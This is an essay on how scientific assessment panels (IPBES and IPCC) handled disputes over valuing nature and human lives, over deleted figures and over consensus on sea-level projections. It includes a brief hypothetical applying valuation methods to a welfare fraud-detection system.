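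These figures leave out the families who bury their dead among the mangroves. An economist could ask how much money they would accept for the loss, but some would find the question insulting. Sebsebe Demissew, an Ethiopian botanist and former member of the panel's expert committee, similarly told Masood that in many non-Western cultures, pricing a forest or a river makes no more sense than asking someone the price of a kidney. Sandra Díaz, an Argentine ecologist who co-led the global assessment, described notable scepticism about ecosystem services among researchers and governments in developing countries. Some social scientists also feared that pricing nature would turn it into a commodity, at the expense of poorer people.

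The two sides had already clashed over the panel's 2016 assessment of pollinators. The assessment found that crops with a market value of up to $577 billion depend on animal pollination, and it included a chapter on the economics. According to Masood, most of the economic information did not make it into the summary for policymakers. Pavan Sukhdev, an Indian economist who was then president of the conservation group WWF, wanted it to be more prominent. The panel's leaders thought this would favour one branch of economics over other disciplines and neglect other ways of valuing species.

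### Eighteen categories and a kaleidoscope

At the panel's second plenary, in 2013, governments used the phrase "nature's benefits to people" in the conceptual framework. In 2017 they changed "benefits" to "contributions", since some of what nature does to people is harmful. *Assessing nature's contributions to people*, published by Díaz, Pascual and colleagues in *Science* in January 2018, made the case for the new term and defined it as everything that living nature contributes to people's quality of life, good or bad. Wolves, for example, keep down the number of deer but also kill sheep.

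The 30 authors, who included Watson and several economists, proposed two ways of describing these contributions. The *generalising* perspective, typical of natural science and economics, has 18 categories that are meant to apply everywhere. They fall into three overlapping groups:

- **Material contributions** are things people use physically, such as food, energy and building materials.
- **Non-material contributions** affect people's minds and social lives, for instance through recreation, inspiration or religious experience.
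- **Regulating contributions** change the conditions people live in, often indirectly, as when soil organisms supply nutrients to crops.

The Millennium Assessment had put culture in its own category, "cultural services", beside provisioning, regulating and supporting services. Díaz and colleagues thought that culture affects all the others. Food is mainly a material contribution because it keeps people alive, but a wedding feast or a religious fast also gives it cultural meaning.

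The *context-specific* perspective has no fixed list of categories. A community describes its relations with nature in its own terms, perhaps as a bundle of contributions tied to fishing or to a sacred grove. *An inclusive approach to assess nature's contributions to people*, an earlier version of the article, compares the generalising perspective to a zoom lens, which shows the same scene in more or less detail, and the context-specific perspective to a kaleidoscope, which produces a different picture at each turn.

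The panel's own assessments show why it might want both. Herders in Europe and Central Asia described how predators kill livestock and also clear away carcasses, and their accounts fitted the 18 categories fairly easily. In the pollinator assessment, some communities spoke of duties they owed to bees and butterflies as totems, which did not fit. Díaz and colleagues point out that this knowledge still supported a government-approved message on strengthening traditional forms of land tenure and governance that protect pollinators. But governments approved that message in 2016, a year before they adopted the new term, so it probably owed more to the dialogue with communities than to the vocabulary.

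### Which objections survive

Leon Braat, editor-in-chief of *Ecosystem Services*, replied with an editorial, *Five reasons why the Science publication …* (2018), explaining why his journal would have rejected the article. A letter to *Science* by de Groot, Costanza and colleagues (2018), which Braat also signed, made the case more calmly. The critics thought that the new term was unnecessary, that it rested on a caricature of their work, and that nobody had shown it would influence policy. They also feared that it would divide the field.

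De Groot and colleagues called "ecosystem services" and "nature's contributions to people" synonyms and warned of "semantic paralysis". Díaz and colleagues replied in *There is more to Nature's Contributions to People than Ecosystem Services* (2018) that ecosystem services are only a subset of nature's contributions. On the definitions alone, the critics have the stronger case. Díaz and colleagues had conceded that at first sight nature's contributions differ little from the Millennium Assessment's ecosystem services, and researchers already used "disservices" for nature's harmful effects. The context-specific perspective is a real addition, but the panel could have added it and kept the old name.

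There was still a political reason to change the name. If people whose knowledge the panel needs dislike working under a term, replacing it may be worthwhile even if the science doesn't require it. Watson met with member governments in Bonn in June 2018, and by his account all 49 that attended supported the change. The other 80 members did not attend, so support may have been widespread, or those present may just have been polite.

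The complaint about caricature is harder to judge. Díaz and colleagues had written that the ecosystem services approach "largely failed to engage" a range of perspectives from the social sciences. Braat replied that more than half of the 650 or so papers in his journal between 2012 and 2017 dealt with social aspects, and that only four of the article's 216 supporting references came from the journal. Maes and colleagues (2018) argued from experience in Europe that work on ecosystem services had gone well beyond economics and ecology. Díaz and colleagues replied that they had set out to explain a concept, not to review a literature. This reply is weak because they had given the literature's failings as a reason to move beyond it.

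However, Braat's count does not show that they were wrong about the field's main direction. A survey of how much farmers would pay for clean water is social science, but it still treats the river as a supplier. Braat himself described the journal's papers on Indigenous knowledge as few but increasing.

The objection about policy still stands. Díaz and colleagues expected the new approach to produce results "more likely to be incorporated into policy and practice", but they gave no evidence for this. Their opponents were also guessing. Dolf de Groot told Masood that talking about nature's contributions to people would not stop the Trump administration from building pipelines through nature reserves, but it isn't obvious that talking about ecosystem services would have stopped it either.

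The dispute split the field, but the split seems to have healed. De Groot, who chaired the Ecosystem Services Partnership, a network of some 3,000 researchers, told Masood that members felt they were being banned. Díaz answered that there was "absolutely no ban". Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Welcoming different perspectives in IPBES*, called for room for both vocabularies. That September, IPBES posted a set of letters to *Nature* under the heading "United by a Common Goal", including one by de Groot and Sukhdev. Watson and de Groot later co-authored *Ecosystem services or nature's contributions?* (Pires, Padgurschi and colleagues, 2020), a study of why researchers in Latin America interpret the two terms differently. Sander Jacobs, who had signed de Groot's letter, co-wrote the panel's 2022 summary on the values of nature.

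A more searching criticism came from Jasper Kenter, an environmental researcher at the University of York, who thought the panel had changed too little. In *IPBES: Don't throw out the baby whilst keeping the bathwater* (2018), he argued that "contributions" has the same fault as "services", since both words describe benefits flowing one way, from nature to people. Neither term covers what people give to nature, such as the centuries of grazing and cutting back trees that have made many meadows and woodlands rich in species. It is also hard to see how a contribution could include a right, which is an end in itself.

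Kenter even thought "contribution" was worse than "service" in one respect, because a service implies that somebody wants it. A company could protect a patch of rainforest to improve its reputation and call the result a contribution without asking the people who live there what they need. He said that he objected to the headline term and that the framework behind it had improved. He proposed putting people's values at the centre and treating services, gifts and sacred places as different things that people may value.

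### The 2022 assessment of values

The panel was already preparing a similar assessment. Governments had approved the first planning for it in 2013, and work began in August 2018, during the dispute. In July 2022 governments approved its summary, Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* of the diverse values of nature. The assessment examines how people value nature, which methods researchers use to find out, and what happens to the results, but does not try to calculate what nature is worth.

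The summary has 22 named authors. At least ten are citizens of countries in Africa, Asia or Latin America, although a few of these work elsewhere. Unai Pascual, an ecological economist based in Spain, had been a lead author of the *Science* article and had told Masood that monetary valuation is the product of a particular culture and economic system. Readers could easily have found out that the authors already had opinions on the subject.

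The authors identified about 79,000 studies that put some kind of value on nature. They took a sample of studies from 2010 to 2020, stratified to cover every region, and closely read the 1,163 that addressed what decision the valuation was for. They sorted the values into three types, and a river can have all three. The shares in the table come from the IPBES media release for the summary.

| Type of value | Why nature matters | Example of a river | Share of studies focused on it |
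|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | It is a means to something people want | It supplies fish to eat | 74% |
| Intrinsic | It is worth protecting for its own sake, whatever people think | The fish have a right to thrive | 20% |
| Relational | People's ties to nature, or to each other through nature, are meaningful | It is part of a community's sense of home | 6% |

These shares suggest that Díaz and colleagues were right in the 2018 dispute about where most of the effort had gone, even if they gave too little credit to the exceptions. Affected people also had little say in the research. About 44% of the studies reported involving them, usually as a source of data, but only 2% consulted them on the findings and 1% involved them at every step.

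Fewer than 5% of the published studies reported that anyone had used the results in a decision. The true figure may be higher, because researchers usually publish before officials decide and seldom go back to check. Studies designed to support a particular decision were more likely to document some use. Pascual and colleagues also found that decision-makers had not used economic valuations significantly more often than other kinds. This counts against de Groot's argument that economic estimates catch policymakers' attention, but it doesn't prove Díaz right either, because hardly any studies documented the use of any kind of valuation.

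### Describing positions without ranking them

Officials often have to weigh different types of values against each other, and Pascual and colleagues distinguish three situations. Some values are *comparable* because they share a unit, such as the cost of a dam and the income from its electricity. Others are *compatible*, meaning they have different units but can appear together. For example, a planner can lay a map of flood risk over a map of fishing grounds to see where flood protection and fishing conflict. The rest are *incommensurable*, meaning no common scale or compensation connects them, such as the jobs a mine may bring and the sacred site it may destroy. Pascual and colleagues advise decision-makers to consider incommensurable values in parallel, for example through respectful discussion with the people affected. Fewer than 1% of the studies did anything like this.

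They took a similar approach to larger disagreements about how societies should change. They described four "pathways" to a sustainable future and said what each one puts first:

- Supporters of a *green economy* want to reform economic institutions and technology. They mostly value nature as an asset and judge policies by total benefit.
- Supporters of *degrowth* want the richest countries to use less energy and material, and put sufficiency and equality first.
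- *Earth stewardship* emphasises local control of land and people's relations with nature, and its supporters want stronger rights for communities.
- Under *nature protection*, the priority is to expand protected areas because other species matter in themselves.

The authors wrote that no single pathway is likely to be universally accepted as the best, and that no feasible plan would resolve every conflict between the pathways. A minister who reads this learns that people who disagree about a national park may accept the same facts about its wildlife, and which value he or she would be rejecting along with a proposal. The list of pathways is open, and the authors mention others, including Andean philosophies of living well.

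The authors favoured some values over others. One of their main messages was that people must shift away from values that overemphasise short-term and individual material gain. They also wanted policymakers to end the dominance of market-based values. An economist who thinks better prices would solve most of the problem could fairly call this taking a side. Pascual and colleagues' best defence is that governments had already committed to the UN's sustainable development goals and a 2050 vision for biodiversity, so the authors could treat sustainability as given and ask which values fit it. This justifies some of the message, but it less clearly justifies telling societies to become less individualistic.

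Governments approved all this line by line in Bonn. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 July 2022* (2022) describes difficult, lengthy negotiations in which delegates skipped lunch and worked into the night. A working group was still finishing the text the day before the session closed, in what the Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 July 2022* calls "another negotiating marathon".

Judging only from their wording, some phrases in the approved text appear to result from this bargaining. A suggestion to make people less dependent on economic development ends with "taking into account the needs of developing countries to raise living standards". A passage on legal rights for rivers and Mother Earth comes with a reminder of national sovereignty over natural resources. A warning about environmental certification schemes mentions "relevant international rules", which would matter to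 countries that export food. If delegates did add these phrases, they were protecting values of their own, and the four pathways remained in the text.

### The same method for automated welfare decisions

IPBES developed this approach for decisions about nature, and applying it to AI is an inference. Suppose a welfare office uses software to detect fraud and stop payments. In one year the software prevents $4 million of overpayments, but it also wrongly stops payments to 500 people, who lose $1,200 each and never get it back. Their losses total $600,000, so on a simple count the gains exceed the losses by $3.4 million.

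Pascual and colleagues describe income weighting, which counts a dollar lost by a poor person as more than a dollar gained by a richer one. Only 5% of the studies they reviewed followed the existing guidelines for taking fairness into account in this way. With a weight of five, the claimants' losses count as $3 million and the software still has a net benefit. With a weight of seven, the losses count as $4.2 million and exceed the gains. An AI risk assessment panel could publish both results and state that the choice of weight is a value judgement. Its economists could say which weights governments use elsewhere, but not which one is right.

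The calculation covers only instrumental value, so the panel would have to look for relational and intrinsic values separately. Relational values are fairly easy to recognise here. Claimants may resent being treated as suspects, or may stop trusting an office where they used to know the caseworker. Intrinsic value needs some adapting, because IPBES uses the term for the worth of nature apart from people, and the welfare case is about people. The nearest equivalent is probably a right that holds however much money the software saves, such as the right to know the reasons for a decision and to challenge it. Engineers who measure error rates would not normally collect evidence on any of this. When it chooses its questions, the panel would need lawyers who know social security, people who have studied welfare offices, and a way to hear from claimants.

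The panel could then set out the main positions, as Pascual and colleagues did with the four pathways. Some people would keep the software as long as its total benefits exceed its costs. Others would forbid any office from pushing a household below a minimum income until a person has checked the case. A third group would require notice and a hearing before any payment stops, and a fourth would keep software out of these decisions. The panel could tell governments which facts matter to each position. The error rate, for example, matters a great deal to the first group but hardly at all to the fourth.

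The panel wouldn't have to treat every position as equally open to debate. Most countries have ratified a UN covenant that recognises a right to social security, and the panel could take that right as given, much as IPBES did with the sustainable development goals. Its legal members would have to explain what the covenant requires, since engineers and ethicists might read much more or much less into it.

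The evidence would also be uneven. Researchers had done fewer valuation studies in Africa than in other regions, and more where money and trained staff were available. The same is probably true of research on welfare claimants' experience of software. IPBES authors found a similar gap in the literature on transformative change. A panel could say plainly whose views are missing, or hold dialogue workshops like those IPBES holds with Indigenous communities.

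## How the climate panel put a price on lives in 1995

Unlike the scientists who assessed nature's values in 2022, a group of economists in the early 1990s treated a similar question about values as one about costs. They were working on a chapter for the second assessment of the climate panel, the IPCC, about the "social cost" of global warming, meaning the damage it would do, expressed in money. That damage includes deaths, so the economists needed a figure for the value of a life. They used lower figures for people in poor countries, and in July 1995 several governments refused to approve a summary that relied on those figures.

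### The value of a statistical life

Economists ask how much people would pay to make their own death slightly less likely, and rarely try to price the life of a particular person. *The Use of Average Damages*, a passage in the IPCC's 2001 assessment, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, although nobody knows whose. That $1 million is the *value of a statistical life*. In general, if people will pay an amount w for a reduction r in their probability of dying, the value is w / r.

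The amount people will pay to avoid a risk depends on how much money they have. For example, someone who earns $30,000 a year might pay $150 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, while someone who earns $2,000 might pay $10. Each gives up 0.5% of a year's income, but the value of a statistical life comes to $1.5 million for the richer person and $100,000 for the poorer one. The philosopher John Broome points out in *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025) that willingness to pay reflects how much people value money as well as how much they value their lives. The poorer person needs the $10 more, so her lower figure doesn't show that her life matters less to her.

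Fred Pearce reported in the *New Scientist* article *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the chapter's economists valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. That ratio is fifteen to one, but the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, put it at ten to one in a protest letter. A different Pearce, the economist David Pearce of University College London, led the chapter.

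### Counting every death the same

Suppose a rich country has a tenth of the world's people and a poor country has the rest, with the incomes above. Warming kills 1,000 people in the rich country and 9,000 in the poor one.

| Value of each death | Rich country's loss | Poor country's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in the rich country, $100,000 in the poor one | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
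| $240,000 everywhere (the average) | $0.24 billion | $2.16 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $1.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $15 billion |

With unequal values, the poor country has 90% of the deaths but less than 40% of the damage. Using an average value for every life raises its share of the damage to 90% but leaves the total at $2.4 billion. Using the rich country's value for every life raises the total to $15 billion. If preventing all the deaths would cost $5 billion, an analyst who compares costs with benefits would advise against it when the total is $2.4 billion and in favour of it when the total is $15 billion.

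### The protest and the defence

The economists estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would do damage worth 1.5% to 2% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%, so Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute concluded that the panel was about to tell governments it was cheaper to do little. David Pearce denied this, saying that the chapter contained plenty to justify action and that he had often called for it himself.

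Before a UN climate conference in Berlin in April 1995, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". In Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the draft summary of the chapter. They wanted the same value for every life, preferably the higher one.

The economists had a better case than many of their opponents allowed. If a poor country's government valued every life at $1.5 million when it planned flood defences, it might spend $1 million to save one person when the same money would save twenty in clinics. A lower figure reflects how much people there can afford to give up. David Pearce also argued that a common value might be legitimate, but that the panel had not asked his team to use one and there was no scientific basis for choosing the higher figure.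 He called the dispute a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

The argument about clinics works when the same people pay for protection and benefit from it. But with climate change, people in rich countries cause much of the risk that people in poor countries face. A villager who would pay $10 to avoid a risk has not agreed to let somebody else impose it on her for $10. Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, therefore wanted economists to ask how much compensation people would accept, since that amount is not limited by their incomes. If the villager demanded $150 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk, the value of a statistical life would be $1.5 million for her too.

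Meyer and Cooper had no measurements of what people in poor countries would demand. They took their figure of $1.5 million per life from the work of Samuel Fankhauser, one of the chapter's authors. They estimated the damage in 2050 at 12% to 130% of gross world product, but they had also raised the value of wetlands and other losses in poor countries and changed the assumptions about warming, so their total doesn't show how much valuing lives equally would add on its own.

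Some of the critics' other objections did not depend on ethics. The economists had adjusted regional damages for local purchasing power, then divided them by national incomes that they had not adjusted. Aubrey Meyer told *New Scientist* that they had also valued future lives on the assumption that poor countries would stay poor, while others on the panel had projected emissions on the assumption that these countries would grow richer.

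### A summary at odds with its chapter

The economists refused to revise the chapter. Under the panel's rules, the summary has to reflect the scientists' text, so the Geneva meeting ended in deadlock. David Pearce suggested the panel could drop the chapter. Governments kept it and approved a summary with heavy qualifications.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* stated that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. It noted that researchers had mostly studied rich countries and often extrapolated their results to poor ones. It accepted that economists sometimes value impacts differently because national circumstances differ. But it added that using a global average value could leave total damage unchanged while greatly increasing developing countries' share, and that using the rich countries' value everywhere would multiply the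 total several times. The table above shows the same pattern.

*How much is a life worth?*, a later retelling on Global Dashboard, says the lead authors went back to redo the analysis. This conflicts with Fred Pearce's report at the time and with the approved summary, where the damage estimates still rest mostly on willingness to pay. Governments left the total at "a few per cent" of world output. A minister who read the summary's warnings would conclude that there was no agreed way to compare lives in different countries, but the chapter's authors had already compared them, on a premise that many of the governments rejected.

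That premise entered the calculation when the economists chose their unit. Adding up willingness to pay across countries assumes that a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, and a reviewer can check all the arithmetic without noticing that assumption. As with inductive risk, the economists had to make the value judgement before they had a result to report. They could still have shown readers both totals, since David Pearce accepted that a common value might be legitimate and the second total would have taken only a few more lines of arithmetic.

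The published literature made this less likely, because almost all of it used unequal values and a team that summarised it faithfully would do the same. Hannah Hughes observes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), her advice for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, that developing countries' concerns still receive less analysis in international journals. De Pryck explains that governments' comments on drafts help authors find controversial statements before the approval session. But India first complained formally only a few months before Geneva, and the economists soon regarded the chapter as finished.

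### Weights, and a chapter on ethics

In 2001 the panel's authors described a way to value lives equally. Analysts can apply income weighting between countries, multiplying each country's losses by a distributional weight. A common formula is

weight = (average world income / country's income)^ε,

where ε is a number that expresses how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If the value of a life is proportional to income and ε is 1, every life gets the same value. In the example, average income is $4,800. A dollar lost in the poor country counts 2.4 times and a dollar lost in the rich country counts 0.16 times, so a life comes to $240,000 in both. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) presents the 2001 advice as a way "to treat all human beings as equal".

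Weighting also weakens David Pearce's 1995 claim that averaging the values would hardly change the study's conclusions. Averaging would hardly change the total damage, but an analyst who weights the damage has to weight the cost of prevention as well. The conclusion then depends on who pays, which the unweighted totals don't show. If the rich country pays the $5 billion, the cost counts as $0.8 billion, and preventing $2.4 billion of damage is clearly worthwhile. If the poor country pays, the cost counts as $12 billion, and prevention no longer looks worthwhile.

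For its fifth assessment, the panel discussed ethics before the authors had finished their drafts, at an expert meeting on economic analysis, costing methods and ethics in Lima in June 2011 (IPCC, 2012). Kolstad, Urama and colleagues (2014) then wrote the chapter *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts and Methods* for the volume on cutting emissions. The 13 authors were mostly economists, but they included two philosophers, Broome and Lukas Meyer. Broome believes that no other philosophers have ever been lead authors for the panel. He wrote about how to value lives and how to add up well-being across people and generations, and Meyer wrote about justice, including whether countries are responsible for emissions from long ago. All 11 contributing authors, who help with parts of a chapter, worked in rich countries.

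Governments then approved a sentence in the volume's summary saying that certain ethical theories imply the use of distributional weights. Broome takes this to mean that every country, including the United States, has agreed that analysts should use them, but a government can accept the sentence without adopting any of the theories.

The approval did not settle the matter. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a new estimate of the harm from greenhouse gases, in which deaths made up more than half the total. The agency used no weights and, by Broome's estimate, valued an American life 35 times as highly as a Bangladeshi one, more than twice the ratio that caused the protest in 1995.

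### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

The governments approved that summary in Berlin in April 2014, during a week that Broome (2014), in *A philosopher at the IPCC*, calls one of the most extraordinary experiences of his academic life. The ethics section came up early, and the plenary sent it to a smaller group, where authors and delegates spent three and a half days on a single page, which grew to three. They argued mainly over whether to mention a right to development, as the developing countries wanted. The section was threatened with deletion, but the plenary approved it without opposition at 1.20 on Friday morning, to applause.

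The biggest fight was over a different part of the draft, with figures that grouped countries as high, upper-middle, lower-middle or low income. They showed that emissions from the upper-middle group had soared over the previous decade. On the last night, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting every figure that used these groups. Many countries objected, but nothing can stay in a summary without consensus.

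The authors asked to keep at least a reference to the figures, which remained in the full report and in a longer technical summary. Saudi Arabia refused this too. The Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its own objection, and Brazil proposed a note in the main report that income groups were not necessarily relevant to policy. Neither proposal succeeded, and the references were cut too. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, compared the result with a leaked draft and called this one of the most conspicuous cuts.

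Both sides of the climate negotiations had reasons to dislike the figures. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news website, emerging economies did not want to appear responsible for most of the recent growth in emissions, and industrialised countries did not want attention drawn to their larger share of past ones. Countries in the same group also differed widely, for example in their energy policies.

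Broome called the deletion censorship, because he saw no scientific error in the figures and thought the reasons were purely political. Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the working group, was less certain that anyone could separate scientific reasons from political ones. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he attributed the difficulty to "entanglements of facts and values", but he too felt that an open discussion of values had come under attack. David Victor, another of the report's authors, told National Geographic (2014) that bodies that need consensus handle politically difficult topics very badly. He saw no cure and advised the public to look more to national assessments. That advice is little help to many developing countries, which, as Hughes points out, rely on the climate panel's reports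 to set their own priorities.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, disagreed with talk of government overreach, although they too had helped write the report. They call this reading misleadingly simple and argue that shielding scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy, according to the abstract on the Stockholm Environment Institute's website. They also objected to the country groups themselves. Space Daily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views* explains that some countries' incomes change so fast that a fixed label hides relevant information.

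An invented example shows how much the choice of income year can matter. Country A is upper-middle income throughout and emits 4 billion tonnes in both 2000 and 2010. Country B is lower-middle income in 2000, when it emits 5 billion tonnes, and upper-middle income in 2010, when it emits 8 billion. If analysts group the countries by their 2010 incomes, the upper-middle group's emissions rise from 9 to 12 billion tonnes. If they use each year's incomes, the group's emissions triple from 4 to 12 billion. If they use 2000 incomes, the group's emissions stay at 4 billion. All three results are correct, but delegates could use them to support different views of who should cut emissions.

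Dubash and colleagues were therefore right that the choice of groups was partly a value judgement. Broome's defence of the figures resembles David Pearce's defence of his chapter. The deletion is still hard to justify. A government that found the groups misleading could have asked for a second graph with different groups, but the coalition removed even the directions for finding the figures.

Dubash and colleagues wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier, about such choices. Earlier talks would probably have helped in 1995 too, while the economists still had time to calculate the damage both ways. The benefit would depend largely on which governments took part. Hughes reports that only about 40 of the panel's 195 members are active in approving its documents, and earlier meetings might just give the same 40 another chance to speak.

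## Sea-level rise in the 2007 climate report and the effects of requiring consensus

Scientists on the climate panel could not agree on how much faster the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, so they left that number out of the fourth assessment in 2007. The report's summary gave a range for sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, which excluded this acceleration, and many readers concluded that the outlook had improved. The scientists made this omission themselves, whereas in Berlin in 2014 governments removed figures that the scientists wanted to keep.

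### A range without the fast ice

Snow adds ice to an ice sheet and surface melting removes it, and in 2007 computer models could estimate both reasonably well. Ice sheets also flow towards the coast, where floating shelves of ice hold the glaciers back. In early 2002 a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B shelf broke up and the glaciers behind it sped up, but the models could not reproduce the break-up or the faster flow. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, and in 2001 the panel had judged it stable until at least 2100.

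Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in the German government's delegation, explained on RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, how the authors had built the new range. These are their best estimates for the scenario with the most warming:

| Cause of the rise by about 2095 | Centimetres |
|---|---|
| Warmer water takes up more space | 28 |
| Mountain glaciers and small ice caps melt | 12 |
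| Snowfall and surface melting on the two ice sheets | −3 |
| The two ice sheets keep losing ice to faster flow at the 1993–2003 rate | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

The third figure is negative because the report projected that extra snow in Antarctica would outweigh melting in Greenland. Including uncertainties, the range for this scenario was 26 to 59 centimetres.

The 3 centimetres for faster flow came from assuming that the recent rate would continue. IPCC (2007) also gives results for two other assumptions. If the faster flow was a short-term adjustment that would fade, the sea would rise 2 centimetres less. If it increased with global temperature, the top of the range would go up by 10 to 20 centimetres, for example from 59 to about 76 in the warmest scenario. The report stresses that it was not possible to assess how likely any of the three was.

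The summary's table therefore had the heading "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below it mentioned the extra 10 to 20 centimetres and warned that larger values were possible. Germany proposed removing the 3 centimetres from the table as well, so that it contained only what the models could estimate. Rahmstorf recalls that nobody supported this, partly because the authors could not recalculate the figures quickly.

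Many journalists compared 59 centimetres, the top of the 2007 range, with 88, the top of the range in the 2001 report, and wrote that the panel had lowered its projection. But the 88 included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice. Without it, the 2001 figure was 70. Rahmstorf subtracted 5 centimetres because the 2001 range ran to 2100 and the 2007 range only to about 2095, and another 3 because the 2001 range covered 95% of model results and the 2007 range 90%. That leaves 62, close to the 2007 figure of 59. The printed range had become narrower even though scientists had become less certain about the ice.

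### Whether consensus was to blame

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) blamed the panel's emphasis on agreement. They argued that it draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then focus on the numbers and overlook the extremes. They thought the panel could have explored what the models left out by using simple extrapolation from past observations or systematic surveys of expert opinion. The environmental magazine Grist reprinted much of the article, including its complaint that the caveats in the chapters are "often cryptic or lost entirely" in the summaries.

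Solomon, Alley and colleagues, who had worked on the 2007 volume, called several of these statements misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and pointed to the summary's written warnings about ice flow. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that a number in a prominent table influences readers more than a qualification in the text, which they often ignore. The summary did contain the warnings, but the newspaper coverage supports Oppenheimer and colleagues' view of how readers would interpret it.

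It is less clear that a drive for consensus caused the omission. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed scientists and studied the panel's documents for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). They concluded that the earlier consensus broke down mainly because of new observations, and that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of their interviewees mentioned pressure to agree.

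Other teams in the same assessment published ranges without much agreement. For climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, they showed the whole spread of plausible results. Another working group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and said how confident it was. So the panel's procedures allowed a wide range, but the sea-level team required agreement before printing a number. The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the panel, saw no "shenanigans" in this. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and said that the 2007 team should have explained why its view had changed.

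### Do panels lean towards caution?

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes the sea-level case as part of a pattern of "erring on the side of least drama". It argues that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The 2007 report could have used the existing ice models with strong caveats, published several rough estimates side by side, or presented its range as a probable minimum, but it took the least alarming course. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

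Brysse and colleagues also describe what can happen to scientists who raise a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often more severe than the ones they published. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, recalled that colleagues who had dismissed an early warning about West Antarctica as alarmist seemed to get more respect and funding than its author.

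This is a problem of inductive risk in which a false alarm also harms the scientists themselves. If missing a hazard would be four times as bad for the public as a false alarm, a panel should announce the hazard when its probability exceeds 1/5. If the members also count the damage to their own reputations, and a false alarm therefore seems four times as bad as before, their threshold rises to 1/2, even if all of them are honest.

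The evidence that panels generally project too little change is mixed. Brysse and colleagues point out that the 2001 report projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, when the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. But the panel's temperature projections were mostly about right, and its first report projected more sea-level rise than followed. Its 1995 assessment also came close. In Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Torbjörn Törnqvist calls the early projections remarkably good. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the panel's best estimate was 8 centimetres over the following three decades, and satellites measured 9. The panel underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by 2 centimetres, so its estimates for the other causes must have been about 1 centimetre too high.

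A more direct challenge came from Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*. They used large language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. Some pairs matched the panel's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers, and others matched those summaries with newspapers. At both steps, writers shifted the emphasis towards the more severe end of the reported range. The political scientist Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, reports that the shift in the panel's own summaries was between 4% and 13% of the largest possible shift, and was largest in 2007. He thinks this "comprehensively refutes" Brysse and colleagues.

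The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Galiani and colleagues test whether a summary faithfully reflects a longer document, while Brysse and colleagues test whether the panel's projections match what happens in the world. The 2007 technical summary had no models of rapid ice flow to draw on, as IPCC (2007) notes, and comparing two documents can't reveal a number that is missing from both. The panel may well have underestimated the ice's contribution to sea-level rise and still emphasised the upper end of the range it published. Galiani and colleagues do weaken the broader claim that the whole process pushes towards caution.

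### Ways to report disagreement

The panel already had a vocabulary for uncertainty in 2007 and has since refined it. Under guidance adopted in 2010, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", much as the biodiversity panel does with its four terms. When confidence is high enough, they may add a probability, such as "very likely" (at least 90%) or "virtually certain" (at least 99%).

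Separating evidence from agreement is useful because ten studies that use the same faulty ice model may agree perfectly, but an author should rate them as weaker evidence than ten independent studies. A "likely" range can still mislead, because it leaves up to one chance in three that the result will fall outside it, and those results may matter most to someone building a sea wall. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) also criticizes terms like "unlikely" because they draw attention to reasons why something won't happen.

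Members who disagree with a finding can also write a minority statement. The panel's procedures allow formal minority reports on the summary for policymakers, but governments rarely use them, according to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*. In Berlin, the Netherlands could not get even a footnote. Unlike a confidence term, a minority statement gives readers the dissenters' reasons. But it may make one stubborn member look as important as twenty colleagues, unless it records how many people hold each view.

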